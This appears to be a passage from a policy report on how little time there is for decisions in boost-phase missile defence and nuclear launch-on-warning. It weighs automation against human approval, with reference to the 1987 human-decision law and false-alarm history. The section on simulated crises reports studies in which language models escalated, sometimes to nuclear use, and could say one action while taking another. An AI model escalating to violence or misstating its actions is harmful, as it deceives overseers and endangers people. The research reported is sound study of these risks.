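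The programme also reflects a change in national policy. In December 2024, the policy in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* was still to rely on nuclear deterrence against large attacks by near-peer countries. Congress replaced that policy a year later, and under the U.S. Code's *Chapter 551* the United States now intends to deploy "a next-generation missile defense shield".

Twelve companies are competing for up to $3.2 billion to build prototype interceptors, which the Space Force wants to demonstrate in orbit by 2028. They have to pass four tests, and all twelve passed the first in August 2026. Each team that passes the second will receive $126 million, and the first to pass it will get another $40 million. Flight tests begin in 2027. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said the Pentagon would decide on production only after the fourth test, and only if the interceptors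 proved affordable and scalable, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026).

In September Guetlein said Golden Dome would prioritise "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", meaning a surprise strike on American leaders or an attack by a country such as North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that a first stage, due in 2028, will connect existing defences and a second, with newer technology, will follow by 2035. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that did everything in the president's order, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on the actual design.

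Golden Dome's funding for 2027 is in doubt. In November, Senate appropriators cut the programme's $17 billion request in their draft bill (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The same week, its deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said work was continuing with funds the Pentagon had already committed (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

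### Where the seconds go

A North Korean missile would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). A boost-phase defence can use only the first few of those minutes. Lamb and Grego put this time at four to five minutes for a liquid-fuelled missile and three for a solid-fuelled one.

For the solid-fuelled kind, Lamb (2026), in *The "Golden Dome"*, gives a more detailed budget:

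- The rocket typically burns for about 170 seconds.
- A missile from the nearest Russian base could reach Seattle after burning for only 150 seconds, so an interceptor protecting Seattle has to hit it by then.
- The defence probably couldn't fire until 45 seconds after ignition, even automatically.
- It would usually need at least 30 seconds more to establish that the rocket was an intercontinental missile on an attack trajectory.

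That leaves 75 seconds for the interceptor's flight and no time for a human decision. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Golden Dome Billion Dollar Gamble*, allows more time: 30 seconds or more to detect and track the launch, then roughly 150 seconds for the interceptor to strike. He doesn't set aside any time for checking what the rocket is.

The defender can add time to this budget by buying more satellites. A satellite in low orbit is within range of any given launch site for only a minute or two before it moves on, which Harrison calls the "absenteeism problem". The defence therefore needs enough satellites for another always to be arriving. If each interceptor flies at speed *v* and has to hit the missile at time *T*, it can cover a circle of radius *v* times its flight time. Dividing the area of the whole orbital shell by the area of that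 circle gives a rough number of satellites:

$$N\approx\frac{4r^2}{v^2\,(T-t_0-w)^2}$$

Here *r* is the distance from the Earth's centre to the orbit, *t₀* is the time of the earliest possible shot and *w* is any wait after that for checking or human approval. The table uses an orbit 300 km up, Lamb's 150 and 45 seconds, and an interceptor speed of 4 km per second, the figure in the American Physical Society's model.

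| Wait before firing (seconds) | Interceptor's flight (seconds) | Reach (km) | Satellites needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 420 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 95 | 380 | 1,200 |
| 30 | 75 | 300 | 2,000 |
| 40 | 65 | 260 | 2,600 |
| 60 | 45 | 180 | 5,500 |
| 90 | 15 | 60 | 49,000 |

The totals are too low because the formula assumes perfectly even spacing and an interceptor that reaches full speed at once. Lamb's own estimate for a 30-second wait and a single solid-fuelled missile is 4,000 interceptors. The ratios between the rows are more reliable. Two cost models in a table published by the Arms Control Association (2025) differ mainly in the time allowed for a decision. Increasing that time from zero to 30 seconds doubles the constellation from 1,000 satellites to 2,000, as it does here.

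It also raises the CBO's estimate of the 20-year cost from $278 billion to $542 billion, an increase of nearly $9 billion for each second. Cheaper rockets would reduce either total only slightly, because launch accounts for less than a tenth of it. These constellations are also small. If ten missiles take off together from the same area, ten interceptors have to be in range, so Lamb's 4,000 becomes 40,000.

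In these models, most of the waiting time that makes the system more expensive is spent checking the target, which an automatic system would also have to do. Lamb and Grego's figure of 1,600 interceptors against four liquid-fuelled North Korean missiles is for a system that fires "without verifying the threat", so neither a human nor a machine checks the target. A faster computer would shorten the check only slightly, because the rocket has to fly for a while before its course shows where it is going.

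An operator could watch the track develop during those 30 seconds and approve the shot at the end. If approval added ten seconds to the wait, the constellation would have to grow by about a third. That is a lot of satellites, but fewer than the check itself requires. Against a liquid-fuelled missile that burns for 289 seconds, the same ten seconds would enlarge the constellation by only about 10 percent.

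The ten-second figure is for an operator who is already at the console and has authority to fire. If the operator had to telephone a general, the wait could easily reach 90 seconds, and no affordable constellation could make up for that delay.

### The same window for an ordinary missile

The time available for a boost-phase intercept doesn't depend on what the rocket is carrying. Glide vehicles and ballistic warheads use the same kind of booster, and a defender can't tell which is on board until the booster has burned out. A boost-phase defence would therefore have no more time if Russia and China scrapped all their gliders.

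Avangard may be one of the easier targets. Its SS-19 booster is liquid-fuelled, so by Lamb and Grego's figures it should burn for a minute or two longer than a modern solid-fuelled ballistic missile. Regional gliders use smaller rockets that burn for less time. If such a rocket burned for 80 seconds, an interceptor fired automatically 45 seconds into the burn could fly only 140 km before burnout. An ordinary ballistic missile on the same rocket would be just as hard to intercept.

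Michael's deadline of 90 seconds is tighter than Lamb's 150. An interceptor fired automatically at 45 seconds would have 45 seconds to reach the missile. If the system spent 30 seconds checking the target first, the interceptor would have 15 seconds and a reach of 60 km, as in the last row of the table. Under this deadline, an automated system that checks its target has little advantage over a person.

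Lamb points out that countries could defeat such a system by building missiles with shorter boost phases, which would leave less time to intercept them. If the interceptor had to hit by 120 seconds instead of 150, a defence that spent 30 seconds on checks would need nearly three times as many satellites. A short enough boost phase would make even an automatic system too slow.

The defender could escape the time pressure by intercepting later. Defense Daily reports that the Space Force also wants its orbital interceptors to work against ballistic missiles in midcourse and gliders in their glide phase. Midcourse, the coast through space after burnout, lasts 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea, so a person would have plenty of time to approve a shot. But by then the missile may have released its decoys. Two MIT researchers argue in Defense One's *Space-based interceptors make even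 less sense now* (2026) that the Pentagon is replacing "one showstopping problem with another".

### A setting from none to fully automated

In August 2026 Guetlein said operators would be able to choose how much of the firing to automate, "from none to fully automated". On 14 September he said control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and that the system would become more automated as the threat accelerated. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) quotes these remarks and calls the arrangement a slider.

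Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome and accept that no chain of command could approve thousands of engagements one by one, but they object that Guetlein described a slider "without deciding who moves it". They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and which engagements the system then takes on by itself and which it refuses. They also ask what happens when a track could be either a launch or debris, or when an adversary has learned what makes the Americans move the slider.

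Guetlein's own priorities raise another difficulty. A decapitation strike is a surprise attack, so it would probably come in peacetime, when the system would be set to require human approval. The frigate Stark's automatic gun was on standby when the Exocets arrived, and an orbital defence could fail in the same way.

Adding a human check would not necessarily make the defence fail completely. Suppose the designers bought just enough satellites for an automatic system that takes 30 seconds to check its target. If a person then takes another ten seconds to approve the shot, each interceptor's reach drops from 300 km to 260 km and the area it covers shrinks by a quarter. A missile launched without warning would have roughly a one in four chance of finding no interceptor in range. If approval took 30 seconds, the chance would be nearly two in three. A defender might accept a one in four gap in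 peacetime in return for a human check on every launch, but it would have to decide that when buying the satellites, years before the system is in use.

Shifting toward automatic firing during a crisis is risky because a launch is easiest to misread when both sides are nervous and may be moving or testing missiles. An adversary could also provoke the shift deliberately and then exploit the rules the automatic mode follows.

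Gopalaswamy and Dant propose writing and exercising the rules in advance. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can set off a public warning within seconds and without human involvement, because officials wrote the rules beforehand and have rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. This is a good model for preparation but a weaker one for firing, since a false siren only sends people to a shelter for ten minutes. Nobody has thousands of intercontinental attacks to rehearse against either, so the orbital rules would have to rely on simulations and on observing other countries' tests and space launches.

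They also argue that the government has paid for sensors and interceptors but not yet for the rule that connects them, the model for rehearsing it or the test that proves it. They work in the industry that hopes to do this work. The Pentagon has started on the connections. DefenseScoop reports that nine companies are helping to develop the command network and that one of the first large tests took place at White Sands in New Mexico in June 2026. Planning slides described by Defense One attribute much of the delay to slow communication between today's systems. Better links could reduce that delay without removing anyone from the decision, but they would not settle who may fire or on what evidence.

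### Authority granted in advance

Pre-delegation, an old way to cope with a shortage of time, differs from automation, though people sometimes describe them as the same. The officer on watch no longer has to call a superior before firing, but still looks at the track when a rocket rises and may notice something the written conditions left out, such as a space launch that China announced the day before.

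If software applies the same written conditions and fires, people have still chosen what counts as an attack, but nobody judges the individual launch. The software will apply those conditions in the same way to a case nobody foresaw. With machine judgement, a program that has learned from past data to estimate whether a launch is hostile may fire for reasons that no commander wrote down or approved.

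The distinction between written rules and learned judgement also matters for accountability. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* warns that software already makes important decisions in space operations within milliseconds, following rules that people wrote months earlier, before any accountable person can reconstruct what happened. Investigators can at least find out who approved a written rule and whether the software followed it, which is much harder with a learned judgement.

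Boost-phase defence leaves no time to consult anyone, so authority to fire must at least be delegated in advance to an officer. The hard choice is whether to keep that officer, who adds perhaps ten seconds, or let software fire under a written rule. Fixed rules look more workable here than in a regional air defence, because there are few rockets and the launch sites are mostly known. One such rule could permit automatic fire only if at least five rockets rose from known missile fields within a minute. This would prevent automatic fire at nearly every innocent launch, but also at a single missile that a North Korean commander might fire or that Russia might launch by accident.

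### A mistaken shot in orbit

Michael's view that automatic fire in space carries little risk assumes that the system identifies its target correctly. A satellite launcher produces the same kind of bright plume as a missile and is sometimes the same rocket. For years Russia launched satellites on the Rokot, a converted version of the SS-19 missile that now carries Avangard.

The worst mistake an automatic system could make would be to shoot down a rocket carrying a spacecraft to orbit. China and Russia launched about 85 such rockets in 2024, a few of them with people on board. At that rate, a system that mistook one launch in a thousand for an attack would shoot down a rocket by mistake about once every 12 years. The United States would have destroyed another nuclear power's rocket over or near that country's own territory, possibly killing its crew, and would then have to persuade the other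 government that software was to blame.

**A missile test** is even harder to distinguish from an attack, because the object is a missile and only its course shows that it is a test. Software could instantly compare each launch with a list of announced tests, but this would work only if the list were complete, and North Korea often doesn't announce its tests.

Wasting a single interceptor would usually be a minor loss, because in the constellation with a reach of 300 km the next satellite arrives about 80 seconds later. But an attacker who knew the firing rule could launch a cheap rocket to draw the interceptor and then send the real missile through the gap. Lamb and Grego give this kind of spoofing as one reason a serious defence might need 40,000 interceptors.

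Launching first and deciding afterwards would reduce some of these dangers. An interceptor fired at 45 seconds could fly towards the rocket while the sensors checked its course, and it would steer to miss unless an officer confirmed the attack before the last few seconds. With Lamb's figures, the officer might have about 90 seconds, with no loss of reach. Each false alarm would waste an interceptor instead of destroying a rocket. The scheme needs a communications link that works during an attack, and other governments might be alarmed by armed interceptors flying at their space launches, even if they always missed. An interceptor that hit unless somebody stopped it would be much more dangerous than one that needed confirmation, because an officer might not intervene in time. On the night of the Gettysburg shoot-down, the officer on watch for the carrier group let almost five minutes pass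 without ordering a ceasefire.

### Star Wars software and the law of 1987

Americans argued about most of this in the 1980s. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against Soviet missiles that critics nicknamed Star Wars. The shield would have needed a vast "battle management" computer program. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, which supports SDI, says this program would collect data from the sensors, give the weapons the information they need to hit their targets, and work out what is left after the first round of shots. It would also give human commanders the means to manage the whole system.

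The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an SDI advisory panel in 1985 because he thought nobody could ever trust the software SDI needed. He argued that the programmers wouldn't know in advance what Soviet missiles and decoys would look like, couldn't test the program in a realistic battle, and wouldn't have time to fix errors during a real one. The panel's remaining members, the Eastport group, reported that December that the software was feasible if the parts of the system worked largely independently, so that one error couldn't bring down the whole system.

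Congress asked its research body, the Office of Technology Assessment, for a detailed study of the technology. The study, published in 1988, found a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war.

Parnas's objection still holds in part, because a defence against a large nuclear attack would get its first realistic test in the war itself. Programmers now have far better tools, and Aegis and Patriot have shown that complicated defensive software can work in combat. But those systems improved through years of use against real aircraft and missiles, which included some terrible mistakes.

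Congress also restricted work on automated firing in section 224 of the defence authorisation act of 4 December 1987, headed "SDI architecture to require human decision making". The section prohibits the federal government from funding or supporting the development of command and control systems for strategic defence against ballistic missiles in the boost or post-boost phase if those systems could open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority".

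Section 224 appears to be still in force. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* lists it in the notes on missile defence and records no repeal, though neighbouring notes record the repeal of several other missile-defence provisions in December 2024. The editors summarise section 224 in the past tense, but they do the same with many old provisions, and an editor's summary can't repeal a law. The latest changes in the notes date from December 2024, so they would not show a repeal in the defence act of December 2025. The section's heading mentions SDI, which no longer exists, but the prohibition applies to boost-phase defence in general.

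If so, a slider that goes all the way to "fully automated" has a legal problem, at least for interceptors that fire during boost. The law prohibits developing a system that *would permit* such fire, so keeping the slider at human approval in peacetime would not be enough. The Pentagon's lawyers might answer that a general who moves the slider is making an affirmative human decision. That reading is fairly natural if missiles are already rising when the general moves it, but strained if the general moved it three weeks earlier. Requiring an officer to confirm the intercept while the interceptor is in flight would fit the law's wording much better. The law does not cover the midcourse or glide phases, so Golden Dome could automate firing in those phases without breaching it.

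A newer provision, Section 5516 in Chapter 551, looks even stricter. It makes targeting, launch authorisation and engagement an "inherently governmental function" that only federal officers, employees or service members may perform. Read literally, it would exclude software. A court or a Pentagon lawyer would be unlikely to accept that reading, because Congress wrote the provision to stop private companies from selling interceptions as a subscription service, and because the literal reading would also ban the automatic modes that American warships have used for decades.

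Congress could repeal or amend section 224. Unless it does, the officials who design the slider need to explain how the slider complies with the section, separately from any review under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

### What supporters and critics expect

Obering (2026), a retired general who once directed the Missile Defense Agency, makes the supporters' case in *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*. He argues that the current defences are decades-old designs for different threats, and that better technology has made a comprehensive shield more achievable than it was under Reagan. Harrison, who doubts the interceptor plan, partly agrees. He calls the sensing and the command and control "complex, but entirely feasible" and worries more about the time available and the number of satellites.

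Critics mainly object that an opponent can defeat the shield for less than it costs to build. Stein and colleagues call it "expensive yet brittle" and write that effective countermeasures are within easy reach of Russia and China. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future, so they test the smaller aims Guetlein has set. North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 intercontinental missiles at once, and a limited Russian or Chinese strike might involve a dozen. If all 20 North Korean missiles were solid-fuelled and launched together, stopping them would take 80,000 interceptors by Lamb's scaling.

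Orbital interceptors are best suited to stopping a single missile. In CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In*, one speaker imagines China firing a "rogue shot" at the United States to test American resolve before invading Taiwan, and argues that the shield would give leaders time to react adequately. Lamb estimates that stopping that one missile would still take about 4,000 satellites if it were solid-fuelled. If the interceptors worked, the president could wait to see whether the missile got through before choosing a response. To gain those extra minutes, a duty officer or software would have to decide, without the president, to fire an interceptor about 75 seconds after the missile's launch.

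## The decision to retaliate with nuclear weapons

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, suggested in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States might need a machine that could order nuclear retaliation. Their paper makes the boldest version of the claim that people are too slow to make this decision.

Lowther and McGiffin argue that deterrence requires an enemy to believe that the United States would detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order before the attack destroyed its leaders or its communications. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, land-based missiles about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles about 15. Lowther and McGiffin think newer weapons will cut the warning time further. They list the Avangard glider, stealthy cruise missiles and a Russian underwater drone, and quote a RAND engineer's estimate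 that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch.

They also consider three other remedies. The United States could build forces that survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains, but it would have to accept many deaths before it responded. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to launch, or place its own missiles close to Russia and China to push them into arms control. In the fourth option, the president would choose responses in advance, and an AI system would detect an attack, pick the response that fitted it and direct the launch.

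If an automated system would retaliate even after the president's death, an enemy would have less reason to kill the president, so the system might prevent an attack. Lowther and McGiffin admit that AI fails often and can't learn nuclear war by repetition, as it learned the game of Go. They say their main concern is the shrinking time for a decision, whichever remedy the country chooses.

But their article uses "six minutes" in two different ways. The RAND engineer's figure is a flight time, while they later write that a president may have "at most, six minutes to make a decision". A six-minute flight leaves a president much less than six minutes to decide.

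### From launch to retaliation

Launch under attack is the option of firing land-based missiles after an enemy has launched its missiles but before they land. The United States adopted this option in 1979, according to War on the Rocks, because it feared that a first strike would leave it unable to retaliate. Experts disagreed about it from the start. The physicist Richard Garwin thought it could strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a Reagan official, denounced it in the *Washington Post*, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

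Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman missiles, became its most persistent critic. The timeline below, from his *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), describes a Russian attack with land-based missiles.

| Minutes after launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the rockets |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that North America is under threat |
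| 4 to 9 | Officers alert the president and connect any advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command describes the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 20 | The president gives the order and proves his or her identity, and the Pentagon's war room transmits the order |
| 20 to 22 | Launch crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles |
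| 22 to 27 | The land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |
| 35 to 40 | American submarines begin to fire |

Blair estimates that the president has about seven minutes to decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts the time for weighing options at two to three minutes at best. The two estimates may be closer than they look, because if the radars do not confirm the attack until minute 15, the president knows that two kinds of sensor agree for only the last two of Blair's seven minutes. Nobody can recall the missiles after launch, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) notes, citing Blair.

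### Which missiles leave the president no time

In Blair's timeline, the briefing ends at minute 10, and the last silo missile launches ten minutes after the president's decision. To launch all the silo missiles before the attack arrives, the president therefore has the attacking missile's flight time minus 20 minutes to decide. To launch only the first ones, the president has the flight time minus 15 minutes. The table shows this decision time for several attacks, using the intercontinental flight times worked out earlier.

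| Attacking missile | Flight time (minutes) | Left for the president, to launch all silo missiles | Left, to launch the first ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based ballistic, most efficient path | 30 | 10 | 15 |
| Intercontinental glider | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| Land-based ballistic, depressed trajectory | 21 | 1 | 6 |
| Submarine-launched ballistic (Lowther and McGiffin's figure) | 15 | none (5 too few) | 0 |
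| Submarine-launched ballistic from 2,000 km, depressed trajectory | 8 | none (12 too few) | none (7 too few) |
| Hypersonic cruise missile (the RAND engineer's figure) | 6 | none (14 too few) | none (9 too few) |

The eight-minute figure comes from the standard equations for a ballistic arc. It assumes the rocket burns out while climbing at 20 degrees, and it leaves out part of the burn. On the most efficient path, the same flight would take about 12 minutes. None of these results is exact, because officials could shorten the early steps in a crisis and would probably skip some of the briefing.

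Automation would help with some of these attacks. Suppose that software took the same four minutes to assess the satellite data and then sent the order instantly. The five-minute salvo would be over by minute nine. If the attacking missiles took between 9 and 20 minutes to arrive, software could therefore launch the whole salvo before they hit, while a president could not. Ordinary submarine-launched missiles, which have been at sea since the 1960s, have flight times in that range. The intercontinental glider is slow enough to leave a president five minutes.

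The hypersonic cruise missile with a six-minute flight would arrive before even software could launch the full salvo, but its flight is that short because it is launched close to the target. At 1.8 km per second it covers about 650 km in six minutes. An ordinary ballistic missile flies 600 km in about the same time, or in about three and a half minutes on a depressed trajectory. Published estimates of the Zircon's range start at about 400 km, and Russia claims about 1,000 km. The nearest American silo field, in Montana, is roughly 1,000 km from the Pacific, so even at the claimed range a Zircon fired from the sea could barely reach it, after a flight of more than nine minutes. Washington is much closer to the coast, so the Zircon threatens the president, who would give the launch order, much more than it threatens the missiles in silos.

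Gliders do create one new difficulty in confirming an attack. American procedure requires confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and radar. To launch every silo missile, the president would have to decide by minute 15 of a glider attack, but a radar near the target would not detect the glider until about minute 21. The president might therefore have to decide from satellite data alone, and an autonomous system might face the same limit.

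By public estimates, Russia has only about a dozen Avangards, so gliders alone could destroy very few of the 400 American silo missiles. Stealthy cruise missiles are a bigger problem for Lowther and McGiffin's proposal. Blair thought those fired by submarines near the coast would probably escape detection for their whole flight, and an automatic system can't respond to an attack its sensors have missed.

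### Seconds over Rawalpindi

Missiles could fly between India and Pakistan within minutes long before either country had a hypersonic one. Their capitals are about 690 km apart, a distance a ballistic missile covers in a little over six minutes. One fired from 200 km away arrives in less than three and a half minutes. Both countries had tested missiles that could make such flights by the late 1990s.

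In July 2025 Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said the country's military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an Indian missile was nuclear-armed. India had fired the missile, a BrahMos, at Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi during the fighting that May. The Week (2025) and NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* reported the remark. The BrahMos is a supersonic cruise missile that flies at nearly Mach 3, well below hypersonic speed.

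Sanaullah's figure is plausible as a warning time. At 900 metres per second, a missile covers 27 to 40 km in 30 to 45 seconds, which is about the distance at which a low-flying missile comes over a ground radar's horizon. If an aircraft launched the missile from 300 km away, the whole flight lasted more than five minutes. But Sanaullah is a politician, and Pakistan has published no data to confirm his figure.

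A longer warning would not have told Pakistan whether the attack was nuclear, because radar can't tell a nuclear warhead from a conventional one. Pakistan found out by waiting for the explosion. India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May, after contact between senior officers on both sides and American diplomacy. The French think tank Ifri (2026) cautions against reading the crisis as a collapse of deterrence.

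On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos missile with no warhead, which crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. Pakistan protested but did not fire back. The Pakistani military said the missile flew for nearly seven minutes at about 40,000 feet, where radar could follow it from early on. An autonomous system programmed to retaliate against any missile that might be nuclear could have started a war in that time.

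### Why a president can wait

The main reply to Lowther and McGiffin is that the United States doesn't have to respond within half an hour. Chambers, Warden and colleagues wrote *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (2019) for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, after Congress asked for a study in 2018. They report that administrations of both parties kept the ability to launch on warning but had a policy of not relying on it, because missile submarines on patrol are very hard to find and would survive an attack.

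Blair's timeline supports the view that only the silo missiles require a quick decision. American submarines begin to fire at minute 35, after the first Russian warheads have landed, even when the president decides at minute 17.

Lowther and McGiffin object that waiting means accepting the deaths of many Americans. But retaliation doesn't stop missiles already in flight, so if deterrence has failed, the first wave kills the same people whether a machine fires back immediately or a president takes time to decide. Launching early might still destroy Russian missiles held back for a second wave, and the prospect of an early launch might deter the attack.

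The United States could remove most of the time pressure by giving up its silo missiles, or by planning never to launch them on warning. But according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, Congress wrote a minimum of 400 deployed land-based missiles into permanent law in the defence act of December 2025. Chambers and colleagues also want to keep the option of a prompt launch, because Russian planners are less likely to attack if they can't be sure of catching the missiles in their silos. This benefit comes from the possibility that a president will launch, so it doesn't require automating the decision.

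### A strike on the leaders

Submarines solve less of the problem if nobody is left to give them orders. Chambers and colleagues call an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time. A president who feared the command system was about to collapse might order a strike too early, to avoid losing the chance. Golden Dome's planners also prioritise defending against a surprise attack of this kind. A missile fired from a few hundred kilometres off the coast could reach Washington before the officers in Blair's timeline had finished briefing the president.

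Governments have ways to retaliate without automation if an attack kills their leaders or cuts them off. American law sets out a line of presidential succession, and airborne command posts can transmit orders if those on the ground are destroyed. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. A British prime minister writes a sealed letter to the captain of each missile submarine, who opens it only if the government appears to have been destroyed. A commander given authority in advance may misuse it, but a person still judges whether the conditions for using it have been met.

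The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, the system Western writers nicknamed the Dead Hand. It entered service in the 1980s. In the account given by the journalist David Hoffman in *The Dead Hand* (2009), it worked in stages:

1. Soviet leaders switched the system on in a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system checked whether it could still reach the high command.
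3. If there had been explosions and the command was silent, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
4. If those officers decided to fire, they launched special rockets that flew over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

The last stage was fast and largely automatic, but officers still had a part in the decision to retaliate. Soviet designers had considered a version of Perimeter without officers, but according to Hoffman, the leadership did not adopt it. Lowther and McGiffin cite Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, who said that Russia had improved Perimeter and that it still worked. Whether officers still have the same role isn't public.

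Perimeter is a poor precedent for automatic launch on warning. It responded to nuclear explosions, which are far harder to misidentify than a pattern on a satellite sensor. It also gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait when a warning was doubtful, because retaliation would follow if the attack proved real. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge the difference from their own proposed system, which would choose a response based on its assessment of missiles that had not yet landed.

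### Three alarms that people rejected

On 9 November 1979 American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a test scenario into the live system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no attack. On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip filled the displays with false missiles, but their number kept changing in ways that made no sense, and the sensors again detected no attack.

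On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm before radar data could settle the matter. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted a system that had only recently entered service. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket plumes.

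These cases are weaker evidence against automation than they first seem. In the two American alarms, people mostly compared readings from different machines, which software could also do. A rule requiring both satellite and radar evidence would probably have blocked all three false alarms. Chambers and colleagues point out that no false alarm has reached the point of a president deciding whether to launch, and that officials have added safeguards since.

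Petrov's reasoning is much harder to automate for the attack that Lowther and McGiffin fear most, a strike on the leadership. Such a strike might involve only a handful of missiles and leave no time for radar confirmation. A machine that had to answer it couldn't dismiss five missiles as too few or wait for a second kind of sensor, so it would have to respond to the kind of evidence Petrov had.

People can also misinterpret accurate sensor data. In January 1995 Russian radars detected a research rocket over the Norwegian Sea, and the warning reportedly reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch, but the radar crews had not received the notice. Mistakes can also happen after the warning stage. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. The crews who receive an order are a further check, which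 an automatic system would remove.

Suppose, for illustration, that automatic retaliation halved the yearly chance of a surprise attack, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. It would lower the total risk of nuclear war only if the yearly chance of an accidental launch stayed below one in 2,000. The American warning system produced two serious false alarms in seven months. Better engineering has surely reduced that rate, but nobody can test the resulting figure, and a mistaken nuclear launch would do far more harm than mistakenly firing an interceptor.

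No country has faced a real nuclear attack since warning satellites came into use, so there is no way to know from the record how often sceptical officers would reject a true alarm. If they did reject one, the United States would lose its silo missiles but could still retaliate with its submarines at sea.

### Simulated crises

Another objection to automation is that it could speed up a crisis until nobody can stop it. In 2020 Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND reported on a war game in which countries in East Asia relied heavily on autonomous forces. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This was a single game about conventional weapons, so it shows that such escalation is possible but is little evidence of how common it would be.

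Researchers have since tested language models in simulated crises. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran five models in simulations of eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days. All five escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with more than 200 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts behaved similarly overall, but the models chose some actions at clearly different rates. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or sociopaths made surprisingly little difference.

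*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, reports the most relevant recent experiment. Three advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other or themselves. On each turn, a model chose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and it could announce one action and take another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, though all-out attacks on cities were rare. No model surrendered. OpenAI's model was usually restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive in games with a known final turn.

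That last result matters to the argument about time because software may behave differently under a deadline, even though it doesn't need minutes to reach a decision. But the models were general-purpose chatbots in a game with no real victims, and a retaliation system could run on fixed rules. Payne's results are a better guide to the risks of asking a chatbot for advice than to the behaviour of a purpose-built launch system.

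People's decisions under the same pressure are not reassuring. Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt built *The Nuclear Biscuit*, a virtual-reality simulation in which the participant plays a president who is warned of incoming Russian missiles and has about 15 minutes to respond. Of the first 79 participants, about 90 percent chose a nuclear strike. They were not presidents, and being offered a menu of nuclear options may have nudged them towards using one. But the result suggests that people protect best against a false alarm in the earlier steps, when warning officers can still check the data, and that much of this protection may be gone by the time a president is considering targets.

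One experiment supports part of Lowther and McGiffin's case. In *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz surveyed British members of parliament and the public about a nuclear threat. Respondents found the threat more credible when the country making it had automated its launch system, because its leaders would find it harder to back down. Automation might therefore deter, but that difficulty would also make an accident harder to stop. By the same reasoning, Russian or Chinese threats would become more credible if those countries copied the system.

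### What the rules require

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first joint statement of its kind by the leaders of the two countries. It is not a treaty, has no means of verification, does not define human control, and does not include Russia.

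Congress adopted a related policy the next month, which Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked to the two presidents' position. The text, in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, states that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Lowther and McGiffin's machine would plainly conflict with that principle, because even though a president would have chosen the responses in advance, no person would act when the launch came. Still, the section is a statement of policy that uses the word "should" and contains no penalty or outright ban.

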